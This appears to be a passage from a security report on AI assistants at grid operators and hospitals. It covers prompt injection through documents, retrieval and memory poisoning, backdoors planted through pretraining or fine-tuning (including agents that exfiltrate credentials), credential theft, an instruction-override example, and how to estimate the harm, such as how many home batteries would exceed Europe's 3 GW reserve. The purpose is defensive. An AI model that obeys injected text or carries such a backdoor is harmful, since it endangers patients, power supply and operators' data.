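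Attackers can also inject instructions through industrial documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that 65.1% of 3,000 injection trials succeeded, on tasks such as procurement and predictive maintenance. Attempts to falsify the output succeeded most often, with a 97% success rate for predictive maintenance.

None of these studies compared the same model in the cloud and on-premises. But the malicious text takes effect after it reaches the model, and it arrives in data that the operator sends there in either case. The test on open-weight models therefore supports the view that a private model stays exposed if it reads outside material. The operator can reduce the risk by restricting that material. If the distributor stopped feeding customers' outage reports to its assistant, the risk would fall equally whether the assistant ran in the cloud or on-premises.

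### Corrupted reference material

Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and adds the closest matches to the text the model receives. Anyone who can alter the store can use a false entry to change the answers given to everyone who asks about that subject, for as long as the entry stays there. A wrong load limit or drug dose is enough, even if the entry contains no instructions to the model.

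For this to work, the attacker must be able to write to the store or to something that feeds it, and the search must select the false entry over genuine ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that the second condition was hard to meet when the attacker could only send queries to an agent and hope it saved them. When the agent's memory already held six genuine entries, the attack succeeded at best 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 28% with a small Llama model. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate was only 6% when the agent retrieved three entries per question instead of ten. According to the paper, a hospital's millions of records would probably make the attack even harder.

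That reassurance holds only where many genuine entries cover the same subject. A distributor may have only one document on how to switch a particular substation, and if an attacker changes it, no genuine entry on that subject remains.

Moving the store into the building protects it from tampering at the provider, but not from false entries that arrive in a supplier's manual or through a contractor's account. The hospital group's assistant also adds to its own reference material, so a planted claim that reaches a signed draft note becomes part of the record.

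### Models altered before delivery

An attacker can also tamper with the model before the operator receives it, usually to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears in the model's input. One way is to publish web pages that a developer will later collect as training text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs about the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They planted 100, 250 or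 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a cue phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Gibberish output is an obvious nuisance for an operator. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a far larger model to steal data. Getting those documents into the training text also takes work. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that about 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would survive into a training collection. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they could do with automated posting.

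In a successor study published in October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor. They trained small models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated as fact that a certain cue called for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model issued this command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the requests that contained the cue. The cue was a company name in a file path, which would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to contact the model after its release. Standard ability tests showed no difference between poisoned and clean models.

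That 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' survival rate, an attacker would need to post on nearly 400 million pages, assuming a comment works as well as a whole document. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the cue, and the model issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. As of late 2026, a few hundred documents can plant a crude backdoor, but an attacker needs far more to plant one that reliably makes an agent take a harmful action. The rate at which models issued the command rose steeply with model size, however, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, which had only 4 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same test on a model as large as those that leading companies sell.

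Someone who publishes an open-weight model can train a backdoor into it directly, without having to slip poisoned data past another developer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models on a mixture of clean and poisoned conversations. The resulting agents worked normally until the computer's date reached 2026. From then on, they also sent the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned it. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor reliably, but a publisher who controls all of the training data can easily include that many.

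The usual advice is to check that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released. However, *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) notes that many models come without any means of verifying their integrity. A valid signature would also not help when the publisher is the attacker. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each action before the agent carries it out. It caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, but all the thefts used the same command, so its performance against thefts that use other commands is unknown.

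Private hosting cannot remove a backdoor from a model's weights, and an operator that downloads its own model must choose a trustworthy publisher. But both harmful commands in these experiments needed to contact an outside address, so a server that cannot open outside connections would have stopped them. A backdoor that altered a switching recommendation would still work on such a server.

### Stolen credentials and searches by an intruder

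An assistant has to log in, usually with its own key or password, to read the historian or a patient's record. Its software may keep that credential in a settings file, in the activity logs or in the hidden instructions that accompany every question. An attacker can obtain the credential through prompt injection, a tampered model or a flaw in the model server software, and can then use it without going through the assistant again. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that an attacker can recover the hidden instructions and to keep secrets out of them.

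The damage depends on what the credential gives access to and where it works. If a cloud assistant queries the historian in the distributor's network, its credential has to work from outside that network. If the assistant runs inside the network, the distributor can reject any use of the credential from elsewhere. Moving the assistant inside is therefore safer, but an intruder who already controls an office laptop may still be able to use the credential.

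Such an intruder can also use the assistant as a search tool. An assistant that has indexed the maintenance log, network diagrams and old emails could find in an afternoon the kind of material that intruders took months to gather at the larger Polish heating plant. A question from a stolen staff account also looks much like any other question. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives a hospital example in which a user tells a poorly secured model to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV.

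In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis demonstrated SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot. The attack used a link on a genuine Microsoft address to make Copilot's company search gather a victim's emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The data could include security codes, as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports, so an attacker could use it for further logins. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which it rated as medium severity because the victim had to click the link. Varonis called it critical.

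An attacker with a stolen staff account can use a model on the operator's premises as easily as one in the cloud. The important safeguard is limiting what each account can search. If the assistant retrieves records for everyone through one account with broad access, an attacker with a receptionist's password may be able to read records that the receptionist isn't authorized to see.

### The effect of moving the model

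| Route | What makes it work | Does the attacker need remote access to the model? | Effect of moving the model on-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through documents, tickets or records | The model reads text that an outsider can write | No | Unchanged, unless the operator also cuts what the model reads |
| Corrupted reference material | The attacker can alter the store or one of its sources, and the search selects the false entry | No | Reduced for tampering at the provider; unchanged for false entries from suppliers and contractors |
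| Tampered training data or weights | Poisoned text reaches the developer, or the operator installs an altered model | No | Unchanged for the backdoor itself, and the operator must now vet the model; blocking outside connections limits some of the harm |
| Theft of the assistant's credentials | The attacker can extract a key that opens other systems | Sometimes; a log or settings file may be enough | Reduced if the key works only inside the network |
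| Searches by an intruder | The intruder controls a staff account, and the assistant can search widely | Yes, though a compromised office laptop provides it | Reduced if staff cannot log in from outside; unchanged for an intruder already inside |

Fully disconnecting the system would protect against stolen credentials and outside logins more than the table suggests, but it would not keep out an instruction in a file that someone carries in.

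### A false entry during a storm

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, argue that labels such as "prompt injection" do not explain how one false document becomes a problem for a whole power system. They sort the risk into five dimensions:

- **Capability emergence:** what AI newly enables attackers and defenders to do.
- **Infiltration pathways:** how a compromise enters through data, models and suppliers.
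- **Cross-system propagation:** how a failure spreads to connected systems.
- **Control authority:** whether people can still make and reverse the decisions that matter.
- **Response capacity:** whether the organisation can detect a failure, contain it and recover.

The evidence is uneven. Of the sources they reviewed, 157 bear on capability emergence and only 23 on propagation between systems.

Their main example is a hypothetical transmission operator whose assistant draws on a corrupted source and recommends an unsafe switching action. The example also fits the fictional distributor. Suppose an attacker steals a maintenance contractor's password and writes in the maintenance log that a certain cable can carry more load after an upgrade. Weeks later, a storm causes thirty faults at once. The assistant finds the entry and suggests supplying a blacked-out district through that cable. The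 suggestion looks reasonable and the engineer has little time to check it, so he or she carries it out. The cable overloads, protective equipment disconnects it, and a second district loses power. Another engineer then asks for a new route and gets one based on the same entry.

The attacker has not touched a breaker, a SCADA screen or the model, and the sequence would be the same whether the AI system ran in the cloud or on a server beside the control room. A typing error by the contractor could also trigger it, so the measures that would stop it are worth having even if no one attacks.

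The distributor can first stop the attack when the note enters the log. Requiring a second proof of identity would prevent the attacker from logging in with only the contractor's stolen password. The distributor could also require its own engineers to approve any change to a load limit, which would stop the note even if the attacker got in. Thapa and colleagues call for this kind of check on where information comes from. Labelling each passage with its author when the assistant retrieves it would help the engineer judge the suggestion, but the model may still follow a false passage despite the label.

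It is most dependable to stop the error before the suggestion reaches the engineer. Conventional grid software can calculate whether a proposed route would overload a cable, using limits from an equipment register that contractors cannot edit. The medical defence worked the same way, testing each claim against findings that the planted text could not alter. The grid check does not have to recognise an attack, but it fails if the register takes its limits from the maintenance log.

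The engineer is a weak safeguard during a storm. Thapa and colleagues propose thresholds at which a decision must go to someone else. The distributor might require a second engineer to approve any route that loads a cable beyond its usual range, and accept that some customers will wait longer for power.

If the switching goes ahead, the protective equipment limits the damage by disconnecting the cable, but this widens the outage. Staff then need to suspect the assistant quickly enough to avoid repeating the mistake. That requires a record of which documents the assistant used for each suggestion, a named person with authority to switch it off, and written switching procedures that engineers still know how to use. If managers let the assistant handle routine faults by itself, no engineer checks the switching, and the calculation against the register becomes the last check before the breaker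 moves.

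## Estimating the harm one compromised AI system could do

In the storm example, one false entry in a maintenance log caused a second district to lose power. A different AI system with the same weakness might do anything from wasting an engineer's afternoon to disturbing a continent's grid. The harm depends mostly on what the system can change and what would stop a bad change. An operator can therefore estimate the harm in advance, without knowing how an attacker would get in.

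### From connections to consequences

The estimate takes four steps.

1. List every connection the AI system has, in both directions, including its data sources, its tools and the supplier's management channel.
2. For each connection, write down what the system can read and what it can change. Go by the permissions on its accounts, not by what it is supposed to do.
3. Find the worst action those permissions allow, assuming an attacker who controls the system completely and understands the equipment.
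4. Ask which protections would still work if the attacker controlled the AI system and everything it can change.

Listing connections can reveal control equipment that nobody had recognized as such. *Cloud-Enabling the Electric Grid with Consequence-driven Approaches* (Stewart and Briones, 2024) describes a utility with fewer than 50,000 customers that has IT staff but outsources its OT. When its customers start buying solar panels and batteries, the utility buys a cloud service to manage them. Stewart and Briones ask whether the utility has just acquired "shadow OT".

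The last step needs the most care. A protective relay measures the current on a line and opens the breaker when the current is too high, without input from a model or an operator. An interlock blocks an unsafe combination of actions, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. Staff who can work the equipment by hand also provide protection, as does a nurse who examines the patient. But a protection counts only if the attacker can't disable it through the compromised system. Many modern relays accept new settings over a network, and an AI system with permission to change those settings would control both the breaker and its safeguard. Human protections can also weaken over time. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene.

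The fictional distributor's assistant can change only the text on the engineer's screen. The worst result is probably a switching sequence that restores power to a line while a repair crew is touching it, rather than a large blackout. The crew would still have one protection, because crews connect a line to the earth before they handle it. If someone energises the line by mistake, the current flows into the ground and a relay disconnects the line almost at once.

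Operators can compare such outcomes by scoring them. Stewart and Briones give each consequence 1, 3 or 5 points for load lost, duration, safety and cost, with weights of 3, 3, 4 and 1. The crew accident might get 1 for load, 1 for duration and 5 for safety, since someone could die, for a weighted total of 26 out of a possible 55. A six-hour outage across a whole district that puts nobody in danger might get 3 for load and 1 for duration, for a total of 12. The weights are a matter of judgement, but with this method operators consider more than lost load when they measure harm.

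### The distance between an assistant and a blackout

To black out a region through the distributor's assistant, an attacker would need five things to happen. The planted text has to change the model's answer, and the engineer has to accept that answer. SCADA and the interlocks have to allow the switching, and the relays have to fail to confine the fault. The disturbance then has to be too big for the surrounding grid to absorb, which is difficult to achieve through a company of this size. If all 400,000 customers lost power while using 2 kW each, the grid would lose 800 MW of demand, and large interconnected grids can withstand bigger losses.

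The steps don't fail independently, so it would be a mistake to give each one a small probability and multiply them together. For example, a storm can leave an engineer no time to check the AI's suggestion and also damage the lines that would otherwise carry the extra load.

Some designs remove steps. An assistant that can open breakers itself no longer needs the engineer's agreement. If other software reuses the assistant's output, a wrong load limit can spread into other decisions before anyone questions it. Thapa and colleagues include this danger in their grid scenario and recommend "bounded deployment", which means deliberately restricting a system's authority, its connections and how far the effects of a failure can reach. A service that sends one command to hundreds of thousands of devices is the opposite, because the size of any one utility no longer limits the disturbance it could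 cause.

### Home batteries and the 3 GW figure

A virtual power plant is a service that controls many small devices, such as home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps, as though they were one power station. Some of these services use AI to decide when each device should draw or supply power. Nobody could review every command to 50,000 homes, so the AI controls the devices directly, unlike in most of the uses that utilities report.

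Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Europe's grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, which falls when a power station suddenly stops. Grid operators keep a reserve that responds automatically. In continental Europe, the EU regulation on operating the transmission grid requires this reserve to cover a sudden imbalance of at least 3 GW in either direction. If the frequency moves by 0.2 hertz or more, half the reserve has to respond within 15 seconds and all of it within 30.

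The figure represents the worst combination of outages that grid operators expect, according to *All Continental Europe TSOs’ proposal for assumptions and methodology* (2025) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Under the proposed method, the operators would start with a reserve of 3 GW and add 100 MW at a time until their model showed it falling short no more than once in 20 years.

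Suppose an attacker takes over a virtual power plant in the evening, when its batteries are each supplying 5 kW, and orders them all to charge at 5 kW. For each home, the grid loses 5 kW of supply and gains 5 kW of demand, a swing of 10 kW. Since 3 GW is 3,000,000 kW, the attacker needs

3,000,000 kW ÷ 10 kW per home = 300,000 homes.

Germany alone had about 2.5 million battery systems by May 2026, according to GTAI's *Germany Books Record Increase in Energy Storage Batteries* (2026), so 300,000 is about 12% of them. The assumed 5 kW per system is also realistic there. According to Clean Energy Wire, Germany's 2.2 million systems had a combined output of almost 16 GW at the end of 2025, and about 80% of storage capacity was in homes. If homes have the same share of the output, home systems average roughly 6 kW each.

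Real services have controlled roughly 2 to 10 kW per device. The German company 1KOMMA5° controlled 500 MW across about 50,000 home systems, or 10 kW each, according to pv magazine's *1KOMMA5° connects 500 MW to Europe’s largest virtual power plant*. The British company Kraken (2025) reported over 2 GW from more than 500,000 devices, or about 4 kW each. Energy-Storage.news describes an older Belgian scheme that counted on only 2 kW per battery. These figures may not all measure a full swing from discharge to charge.

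| Swing per home or device | Basis | Number needed for 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | Full discharge to full charge; also the 1KOMMA5° average | 300,000 |
| 5 kW | Battery idle when the command arrives | 600,000 |
| 4 kW | Kraken average | 750,000 |
| 2 kW | Belgian scheme | 1,500,000 |

No single service in these sources had reached 3 GW, but these services are growing quickly. ESS News' *Kiwigrid launches pan-European VPP platform* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 1KOMMA5° said it had 1 GW under management. The company aims for almost 20 GW by 2030, according to its own publicity.

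### Remotely managed inverters

Manufacturers of solar equipment passed 3 GW long ago. An inverter converts the direct current from panels or a battery into the alternating current the grid uses, and most small inverters connect to the manufacturer's cloud service for monitoring and updates. The main public study of the danger is *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the solar trade association SolarPower Europe commissioned from the engineering consultancy DNV.

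DNV assumed that each manufacturer could reach 70% of the inverters it had shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023, and so counted seven manufacturers able to manipulate more than 10 GW each. Applying 70% to the study's rounded shipment figures gives six, with a seventh at about 9 GW, which makes little difference to the argument. More importantly, these figures are rated capacity. Panels produce nothing at night and seldom all reach full output together, so an attacker who switched off 10 GW of inverters would usually remove much less than 10 GW of power.

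DNV chose 3 GW as a threshold because it is the size of the European reserve, which matches the regulation. But DNV treats a 3 GW loss as more serious in the study's summary than in its analysis. In the summary, it warns that a targeted compromise of 3 GW can have significant implications for the grid. In the scoring table, it rates a loss below 3 GW as "insignificant", a sudden loss of 3 to 10 GW as "moderate", and only a sudden loss above 10 GW as "critical". DNV estimates that a sudden loss above 10 GW would most likely set off a chain of further outages, but adds that setting a more precise limit needs more research. The detailed simulation results are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

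DNV's threat ranking also shows why an operator should estimate harm separately from likelihood. DNV multiplies scores from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood. Malicious inverter software, sent out with the manufacturer's cooperation, scores 5 × 5 × 1 = 25. Misuse of an installer's or other third party's access scores 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, although it would affect far fewer inverters. DNV puts both in its "high" band and says nobody can predict the likelihood accurately. An operator who sorted threats by score would still deal with the less damaging one first.

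### What the 3 GW sum ignores

A single loss slightly above 3 GW would probably not black out Europe on an ordinary day, although the calculation treats 3 GW as the threshold for a blackout. In 2023 two French nuclear plants tripped together and the grid lost 2.66 GW. DNV notes that the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, well above the level at which grid operators automatically cut off customers to save the rest of the system. The drop of about 0.12 Hz was also well short of the 0.2 Hz deviation that activates the full reserve.

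If the commands reach homes over ten minutes instead of a few seconds, slower reserves can take over. But an attacker who keeps control of the batteries could repeatedly switch them between charging and discharging, which a reserve sized for one large failure may handle less well. The 3 GW figure applies only to continental Europe. Great Britain, Ireland and the Nordic countries have separate grids whose operators plan for the largest loss a single failure could cause there, so fewer homes might be enough.

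The most important omission from the sum is voltage, which depends on local conditions. On 28 April 2025, generators in southern and central Spain tripped in three groups of 355, 727 and 928 MW within about 20 seconds. The total was 2 GW, less than the reserve covers, yet mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that voltage rose too high and disconnected more generators, which raised the voltage further. Automatic disconnection of customers started but couldn't stop a failure of this kind. The panel found a combination of technical causes and did not list a cyberattack among them. The blackout also briefly affected a small area of southern France at the Spanish border but did not significantly disturb the rest of the European grid.

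DNV's main worry about inverters is also voltage. Besides power that does useful work, an inverter can supply or absorb reactive power, which raises or lowers the local voltage. An attacker who repeatedly switched many inverters between supplying and absorbing reactive power could make the voltage swing fast enough to trip larger generators nearby. This attack depends more on the number of homes affected in one region than on the total across the continent.

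The inverter's safety settings may not help. European standards require it to disconnect when voltage or frequency leaves a permitted range, but someone with enough remote access can change those settings. A limit built into the battery, such as one that makes output change slowly whatever the command, would provide independent protection if no remote account could remove it. Running the service's AI model in the company's own building would not change the estimate, because the model would still send commands to the same batteries.

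### A hospital assistant that stops or misleads

The hospital group's assistant can do harm by becoming unavailable or by giving plausible but wrong advice, though it can't cut off anyone's oxygen.

If only the assistant stops, clinicians write their own notes and nurses set priorities without its advice. Work slows down, but everyone notices and knows what to do. The harm is much greater if an attacker uses the assistant's credentials, or its supplier's maintenance login, to disable the shared record system, because all four hospitals then switch to paper. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on hospital outages, reports that hospitals forced onto paper by an attack stay on it for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million. If the group's emergency departments see a total of 1,000 patients a day, about 24,000 people would pass through in that time.

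A subtle error affects fewer people but can last longer. The number of patients wrongly placed in the queue is the number of arrivals per day, times the share the assistant misjudges, times the share of those errors that nurses miss, times the days until someone notices. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive each day, an attacker has corrupted the assistant's reference material so that it ranks 1 in 100 too low, and nurses correct nine out of ten of these errors. One patient a day then waits too long, or 30 in a month. If nurses have grown used to good advice and correct only half the errors, 150 patients a month wait too long. These rates are invented, and many of those patients would come to no harm. But the result depends heavily on how many errors nurses catch, and a hospital can measure how often they overrule the assistant.

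Clinical checks need the same test of independence as relays. If a false note removes a penicillin allergy from the record, prescribing software that reads the record will approve penicillin. Asking the patient about allergies is an independent check, but it is impossible if the patient is unconscious. Nurses provide a better check if they take the patient's pulse and blood pressure before looking at the assistant's suggestion.

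### One fault in many hospitals

The estimates so far cover one operator or one fleet. They grow when common-mode failure is included, because many organisations may use the same model, provider or update and so fail together. In the best measured example, on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software that crashed millions of Windows machines at about the same time. No attacker or AI model supplier was involved.

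*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao et al., 2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34.0%). Connections to health record systems had an average of six outages a day before the update and 128 on the day itself.

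The researchers then tried to identify each of the 1,098 services that had failed. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing records and scans or monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Of the disruptions found by scanning network addresses, 58.1% ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than two days.

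The method covered only hospitals that use the Epic record system, and it could not detect equipment with no presence on the internet. It also could not show whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed. But the jump on the day of the update is too large to be routine problems.

Falcon ran on the hospitals' own computers, but owning the machines did not make the hospitals independent of each other, because all the machines accepted the same update. Repair took longer because someone had to work on each affected computer in person. This matters to a hospital choosing where to run an AI model. The same kind of failure could result from a mistake by a supplier that updates AI servers in hundreds of hospitals, or from an attacker taking over the supplier's management channel.

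### One shared service or many separate servers

Suppose 20 hospital groups each have a 5% chance per year of losing their AI system for a week. On average, one group loses its system each year, whether they share a cloud service or run separate servers. But if they share one service that fails as a unit, no group loses its system in most years, and about once in 20 years all 20 lose it in the same week, so neighbouring hospitals can't help each other. If they run separate servers that fail independently, the chance of all 20 failing together is practically zero.

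Separate servers are rarely that independent. Reliability engineers call the share of failures that hit every copy at once the beta factor. If one failure in ten has a common cause, all 20 groups lose their systems together about once in 200 years, and if half do, about once in 40 years. Nobody has published a beta factor for hospital AI servers, so these figures only show how quickly the benefit of separation shrinks as that share grows. The 5% figure may also differ between a large provider and a small hospital's own server.

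Thapa and colleagues list many places where a common cause of failure can go unnoticed, including training data, model weights, software libraries, hardware and update channels. Two hospital groups may have different servers and staff, yet run the same open-weight model on the same model-serving software. A backdoor in the weights would then be present in both. A flaw in the serving software would be too, although an attacker would still have to reach each group's installation to exploit it. For their failures to be independent, the groups would need different software and suppliers, and few hospitals can afford to choose theirs just to differ from their neighbours.

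Sharing a supplier does less damage if the equipment can run without it. SolarPower Europe's study reports that when attackers hit the wind turbine maker Nordex in March 2022, the company cut its remote connections to wind farms, and the farms kept operating. Hospitals that share an AI supplier can install its updates on different days, so that if an update fails at one hospital, the others have warning. Staggering updates would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, but it gives no warning of a backdoor that stays hidden until it activates in every copy at the same time.

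## Choosing where the model runs

The choice of hosting determines which companies can read the operator's questions, who can log in to the model server and what still works when the internet connection fails. But a false entry in a maintenance log can mislead a model wherever it runs. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of hosting, though products differ and a contract can shift some of the duties.

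| | Cloud | Managed on-premises | Self-run | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and data go | The provider's data centre | Equipment in the operator's building, unless the operator connects outside services | The operator's own server | A server on an isolated network |
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The supplier controls them, although the file is in the building | The operator | The operator, or the supplier if the model is closed |
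| Who can log in | The operator's users; provider staff, within the provider's own controls | The operator's users; the supplier runs the equipment | The operator's users, administrators and contractors | People on the isolated network |
| Who patches | The provider, except for the operator's own application | The supplier, except for the operator's own application | The operator | The operator or supplier, using files that someone carries in |
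| Outside links that remain | One for every request | The management channel and any services the operator connects | Downloads, remote logins and agent tools, unless the operator blocks them | None, apart from the manual transfer |
| If the link fails | The assistant stops | Running software may continue; management stops and logins may fail | The assistant continues for users on site | Nothing changes |
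| Models available | The widest choice, including the newest closed models | Those the supplier offers on site in that country | Open-weight models | Open-weight models and a few closed ones sold for isolated sites |

Operators can use cloud hosting without relying on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, because some cloud providers also run open-weight models. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a new service from the German company Hetzner as an example. An operator that starts with an open-weight model in the cloud can later move the same model into its own building without asking the developer.

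### Which duties stay with the operator

Cloud providers secure some layers of a system and their customers secure the rest, an arrangement called shared responsibility. *Use Case-Informed Framework for Utility Cloud Migration* (Stewart, Morgan and Stolworthy, 2024), a paper for the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, applies the idea to electric utilities. The division depends on which of three types of service the utility buys.

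With infrastructure as a service, the operator rents a machine in someone else's data centre but must install and patch the model server itself. With platform as a service, the provider runs the model server, and the operator writes the application that sends requests to it. With software as a service, the operator buys a finished assistant and manages only its accounts, settings and data. The US National Security Agency warns in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) that a customer's duties differ greatly between these three services and that customer and provider are both accountable for security.

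Some duties always stay with the operator. Stewart and colleagues note that the utility must do much of the work of classifying and protecting data at the outset. The provider can't tell that one file holds a press release and another shows which substations supply a hospital. The operator also decides who gets an account, what the assistant may search and how staff work without it. The provider can't correct the mistake if a hospital gives every account access to all its records.

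The split can also be hard to see from the invoice. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes two ways to use the company's Claude models through an account with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). One is Anthropic's own platform, with AWS handling logins and billing. The other is Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from many developers, where AWS is the data processor. A hospital needs to know which one it bought to determine which company must sign its privacy contract.

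Stewart and colleagues suggest choosing where to host an application based on the consequences of failure, which they rank much as Stewart and Briones do. A use with very high consequences might stay out of the cloud, one with moderate consequences that needs fast responses might be split between the cloud and the site, and one with low consequences could run in the cloud. The utility would also consider what happens if it doesn't adopt the new application.

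This ranking helps an operator guard against the loss of the provider or the network. Stewart and colleagues call a cloud supplier a possible single point of failure, since an attack on the supplier can have serious consequences for the utility. But the ranking can mislead an operator about harm that arrives in the data, because keeping a high-scoring use out of the cloud would not prevent it.

The same paper also makes a case for the cloud. Small utilities often lack the staff to keep up with security, while large providers have teams that do little else. Providers can also keep copies of a system in distant places, whereas a server beside the control room is in the same danger as the control room. Ukraine's grid company, Ukrenergo, relied on Microsoft's cloud services to keep operating through missile strikes and cyberattacks, although this account comes from Microsoft.

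### Claude and OpenAI models in the customer's building

Until December 2026, an operator that wanted to use Claude had to send its requests to the cloud. On 2 December, AWS began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The models run in AWS AI Factories, which AWS launched a year earlier (AWS, 2025). The customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and manages the computers, an arrangement this report calls managed on-premises hosting.

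If the distributor bought an AI Factory, an engineer's question would travel to it from the office network over a private connection within the same facility. Chips in the building would run the model, and the answer would come back over the same connection. AWS says that prompts and responses can stay within the AI Factory, and that data leaves only if the customer chooses to connect services in an AWS region, a group of Amazon's data centres.

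Amazon also promises that its staff can't see what customers ask. It calls this "Zero Operator Access" and enforces it with Nitro v7, a combination of hardware and software that isolates customers' work. Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to the host computers or read their memory. Anthropic has no access to the content either, and neither company trains models on it. Cornelißen considers this a real improvement on the ordinary cloud but found no independent audit of the protection.

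The customer has fewer models to choose from than in the cloud. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are available, but Fable, Anthropic's strongest public line, is offered only in a limited number of regions. New models arrive when AWS and Anthropic release them. According to Cornelißen, neither company has said that a customer owns the weights or could take them elsewhere.

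The OpenAI part of the offer is less well documented. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) both report that AI Factories will carry OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Amazon's announcement, however, is about Claude, and a post by OpenAI (2026) the day before described the use of its models on Bedrock, a cloud service. An operator that wants a particular OpenAI model on site should get the model's name and delivery date in writing.

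The product is aimed at large organisations. Amazon names three that are looking to run Claude on site: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras. None of them is a grid company, water utility or hospital. Installation takes about three to six months once the data centre is ready. AWS sets the price for each customer after a joint assessment. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) reports finding no list of countries where the product is available and no statement of whether it had moved beyond preview.

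Several organisations can share an AI Factory if they trust each other, so a group of hospitals or utilities could split the cost. However, a single failure could then affect all of them, as it could if they shared a cloud service, and they would not have the spare data centres that a large cloud provider can switch to.

### What an attacker could reach through the management link

A model that runs on site can still be managed remotely. Business Quarter reports that an AWS AI Factory stays connected to a parent AWS region, and AWS confirms that administrators manage it through that region's standard web console and programming interfaces. Only AWS personnel may operate the equipment itself.

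AWS gives more detail about the link in its documentation for Outposts, an older product that also places AWS-run computers in a customer's building. AI Factories may work differently, so these details are mainly useful for deciding what to ask. Outposts equipment opens the connection from inside the building, through a virtual private network. AWS uses the link for control traffic, monitoring, and firmware and software updates. The link also carries customer data when the customer's local and cloud systems exchange it.

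What an attacker gains depends on which part of this arrangement they control. The table combines AWS's statements about both products with what seems to follow from them.

| What the attacker controls | What they could probably do | What should stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The network between the building and the region | Cut the link, which stops management and perhaps logins | The content of the encrypted traffic |
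| An operator's administrator account | Stop the assistant, give other accounts access, or connect outside storage and copy data to it | The underlying hardware and other customers' equipment |
| AWS's own management systems | Withhold updates, disrupt the service or try to send a harmful update, possibly to many customers | Prompts in memory and encrypted data, if the isolation holds |

Stolen administrator accounts deserve the most attention because attacks that use them require the least skill. The attackers at Change Healthcare also started with stolen login details. An intruder with the right account can connect outside services, so AWS's assurance that data stays inside unless the customer connects such services doesn't protect against this attack. The operator can require a second proof of identity, accept administrator logins only from its own network, and require a second person's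 approval before any account connects outside storage.

Taking over AWS's management systems would be far harder, but the consequences are less certain. If AI Factories receive firmware through their link as Outposts do, AWS supplies both the isolation and the updates to it. It's unclear from AWS's public documents whether a malicious update could weaken the isolation. Researchers have also attacked similar protected hardware, so an operator shouldn't treat the isolation as absolute.

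Neither product's documents describe a path from the management link to the operator's control network. However, the AI Factory has its own local connection to the operator's other systems. An attacker who took over an application on it could try any address that the operator's firewall lets that application contact. The firewall should let the distributor's assistant contact only the historian copy, the maintenance log and the outage reports, with no route to SCADA.

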